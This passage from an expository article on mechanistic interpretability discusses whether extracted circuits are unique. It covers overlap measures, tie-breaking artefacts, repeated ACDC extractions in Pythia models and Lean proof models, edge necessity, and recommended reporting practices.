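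Wen and colleagues point out that none of this rules out explaining a particular model with a whole circuit. A test of the whole circuit includes the values and MLPs that an attention pattern leaves out. One such test, suggested by the balance condition, is to add matched pairs to a prompt and check that neither the model nor the circuit changes its answer. The theorem does not determine how many different circuits a single trained model contains.

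### Weight-sparse models that write proof steps

How similar two models seem also depends on how a researcher compares their circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million weights to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A prompt lists assumptions and a goal, and the model has to give the next command. If the goal is "*p* and *q*" and the assumptions include a proof of each, the right command combines the two proofs. Four tasks need a single rule like this, and five need several. Some models were dense and others had up to 90% of their weights set to zero, which is far less sparse than the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues.

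Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of graph:

| Graph | Possible nodes | How they selected it |
|---|---|---|
| core circuit | attention outputs and MLP neurons | the mask with the most exactly right answers |
| extended support graph | also reads, writes, queries, keys and values | the same |
| fixed-loss pruning graph | the same as the extended graph | the smallest tested set of top-ranked nodes that stays within a loss budget |

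They then compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights set to zero. Their measure was the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in either. Each set contained the ten highest-scoring items. On prompts that both models solved, the results were:

| Items compared | Jaccard index | Items shared, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| groups of similar connections | 0.163 | about 3 |
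| attention heads, ties broken by list order | 0.666 | about 8 |
| attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | about 0.5 |

The two models appear to share most of their important heads only because of how the program broke ties. Many heads had the same score, and the program chose whichever came first in its list, so it tended to choose the same ones in both models. For instance, if 128 heads all tie, taking the first ten in each model gives a perfect match, while choosing ten at random for each gives a Jaccard index of about 0.04.

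The overlap between groups of connections was also close to chance, which was 0.155 for random selection that favoured high-scoring groups. But when half of the sparse model's weights were zero, its overlap index with the dense model was 0.326, compared with 0.186 for random selection. The models were trained separately, so low overlap may reflect real differences between them and doesn't show that either one contains several circuits.

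A high index can be just as uninformative. When Sheng and Fu extracted graphs twice from the same model, the index was between 0.78 and 0.80. But for the 75%-sparse model, random selection alone gave 0.75 to 0.77, presumably because there were few groups to choose from. The two extractions' rankings of the groups were better evidence of agreement, since they matched much more closely than chance would predict.

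Some claims about size were more stable. Sheng and Fu compared models that had gone through the same reinforcement learning from three different starting points. Extracting the core circuit again did not change how the three ranked by circuit size. In the other two graphs, the ranking was also the same whether queries and keys were joint or separate nodes. The ranking did change with the loss budget in the fixed-loss graph, where the starting point with the largest circuits at a budget of 0.04 had the second largest at 0.08 and above.

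They also identified the nodes that appear in the circuit for a combined task but not in the circuits for its component rules. In the 75%-sparse model after reinforcement learning, ablating them all lowered accuracy on the five combined tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. This is evidence that the extra nodes are necessary as a group for combining rules. But each group had thousands of nodes, and in some of the other models, ablating them did not lower accuracy on certain tasks.

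### Many circuits from the same model

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests more directly how much circuits vary within one model. The task is to copy from earlier in the prompt, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". The researchers built a set of prompts from words in each of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and added a mixed set as a control. For each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran ACDC three times on each set, with fresh prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits in total.

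Circuits from different bands had many different edges, but circuits from the same band differed almost as much. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.366 for circuits from different bands and 0.385 for circuits from the same band. The differences between bands are therefore weak evidence that models process rare and common words differently.

The differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. A circuit was about as accurate on prompts from another run in its band as on prompts from its own run. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits improved performance on the other bands' prompts 81% to 97% as much as on their own band's prompts. In the four larger models, copying the residual stream at the last token from one prompt to another made the model give the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, even when the prompts came from different bands. A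 smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found that circuits with different edges worked on one another's prompts.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or ignore it and use a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

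The gap between node tests and edge tests also appeared when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts. In the largest model, keeping only the edges common to all five sets of prompts gave an accuracy of about 12%. Also keeping all other outgoing edges from the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points.

### One mechanism or a question without an answer

These results could mean that there is no single correct circuit for a behaviour. If several circuits satisfy every criterion, more data of the same kind can't show which is right. Méloux and colleagues describe two responses to this possibility. Researchers could stop expecting a unique explanation and require only that an explanation let them predict and control the model's behaviour. Or they could adopt stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out.

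On the other reading, there is one mechanism, but edges are too fine a level to look for it. The copying results fit this well. The edges found with at least three of the five prompt sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. The edges found with all five sets also involved a disproportionate number of the heads that earlier researchers had linked to copying.

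The evidence favours the second reading on how a model copies, and the first on exactly which edges it uses. But equal performance doesn't prove that two circuits describe one mechanism. In the earlier model that closes quotes by two routes, a circuit with only route A gives the same answer to every prompt as a circuit with only route B, even though the routes are physically separate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges that its results can't establish whether the models contain several independent pathways.

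Deleting groups of edges from the intact model can help distinguish these cases, much as deleting pairs reveals single edges that can substitute for each other. If the model still performs the task after we delete either circuit's unique edges alone, but fails after we delete both groups, a full explanation has to include both groups.

The prompts also have to vary enough to reveal circuits that follow different rules, such as the replication's pronoun circuits that followed the wrong name.

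### Edges that only some circuits need

An edge can be necessary inside one valid circuit and absent from another, like the edges of route A in the two-route model. Ablating single edges inside a circuit therefore shows which edges that circuit requires, but the model may be able to perform the task without them.

If adding edges never breaks a working circuit, then an edge is necessary in the intact model exactly when every sufficient circuit contains it. If the model still works without edge *e*, the remaining edges form a sufficient circuit that lacks *e*. Conversely, if some sufficient circuit lacks *e*, then restoring every other edge leaves the model working, by the assumption.

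Repeated extraction can therefore show that an edge is unnecessary more easily than it can show that the edge is necessary. A single good circuit without the edge shows that the task can be done without it, provided that adding edges does no harm. If the edge appears in every run, the search may be consistently selecting it over a substitute, so the researcher still has to ablate it in the intact model.

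In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, between 52% and 79% of circuit edges in models with at least 160 million parameters were missing from at least one other circuit from the same band that performed equally well. Each circuit in these models still passed the usual group tests. It kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band, and removing it left almost no correct answers. Circuits with different edges can all be necessary as groups if they share a few edges that the model can't do without.

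The edges that appear in every run may not form a working circuit. In the two-route model, keeping only those edges would leave only the shared edge, which performs at chance. Keeping the edges that appear in most runs worked well for copying, but it can fail in the same way. If there were three interchangeable routes and each run found one at random, each route would appear in about a third of the runs, and a majority vote would discard them all. Researchers who combine runs should therefore test the combined circuit as if it were new.

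### What a study should report

Sheng and Fu and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* both recommend ways to make circuit studies easier to compare. Together with the results above, they suggest reporting the following:

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| seeds | how many runs succeeded and failed, and whether they differed in the starting mask, the prompts or the trained model | each is a different source of variation |
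| ablation | the replacement signal and the data it comes from | an edge can matter under one replacement and not another |
| threshold | the loss or accuracy required, and the results at nearby values | the ranking of circuit sizes in the Lean study changed with the loss budget |
| comparison level | single weights, edges between components, or whole heads, and how ties are broken | the overlap of heads fell from 0.666 to 0.028 when ties were broken at random |
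| random baseline | the overlap of random sets of the same size from the same candidates | an index of 0.78 was barely above chance in one model |
| shared edges | the share of successful runs that contain each edge, and the effect of deleting it from the intact model | an edge found in every run may still have a substitute |

The random baseline depends heavily on how many edges the model has. Two random circuits of 500 edges share about 25 edges if the model has 10,000, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.03. If the model has only 1,000, they share about 250, and the index is 0.33.

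Results for different models should also be kept separate. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the share of edges common to all conditions had a correlation of 0.96 with relative circuit size across all five models pooled together, but an average correlation of 0.01 within individual models.

The same researchers recommend at least three extractions per condition, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Extracting their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours, but extraction from small sparse models takes much less. Gao and colleagues already run their search 256 times for each model and task, so they could compare the successful circuits with little extra computation, although the runs also differ in settings.

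In a hypothetical example, researchers search for the quote circuit 50 times with different starting masks. They report that 46 runs reached a loss of 0.15 under mean ablation and that six edges appeared in all 46 circuits. They also report that deleting any one of four of these edges from the intact model raised the loss above 0.15, while deleting either of the other two did not. A reader could conclude that the model needs each of the four edges but can work when either one of the other two is missing, even though every successful run found both.
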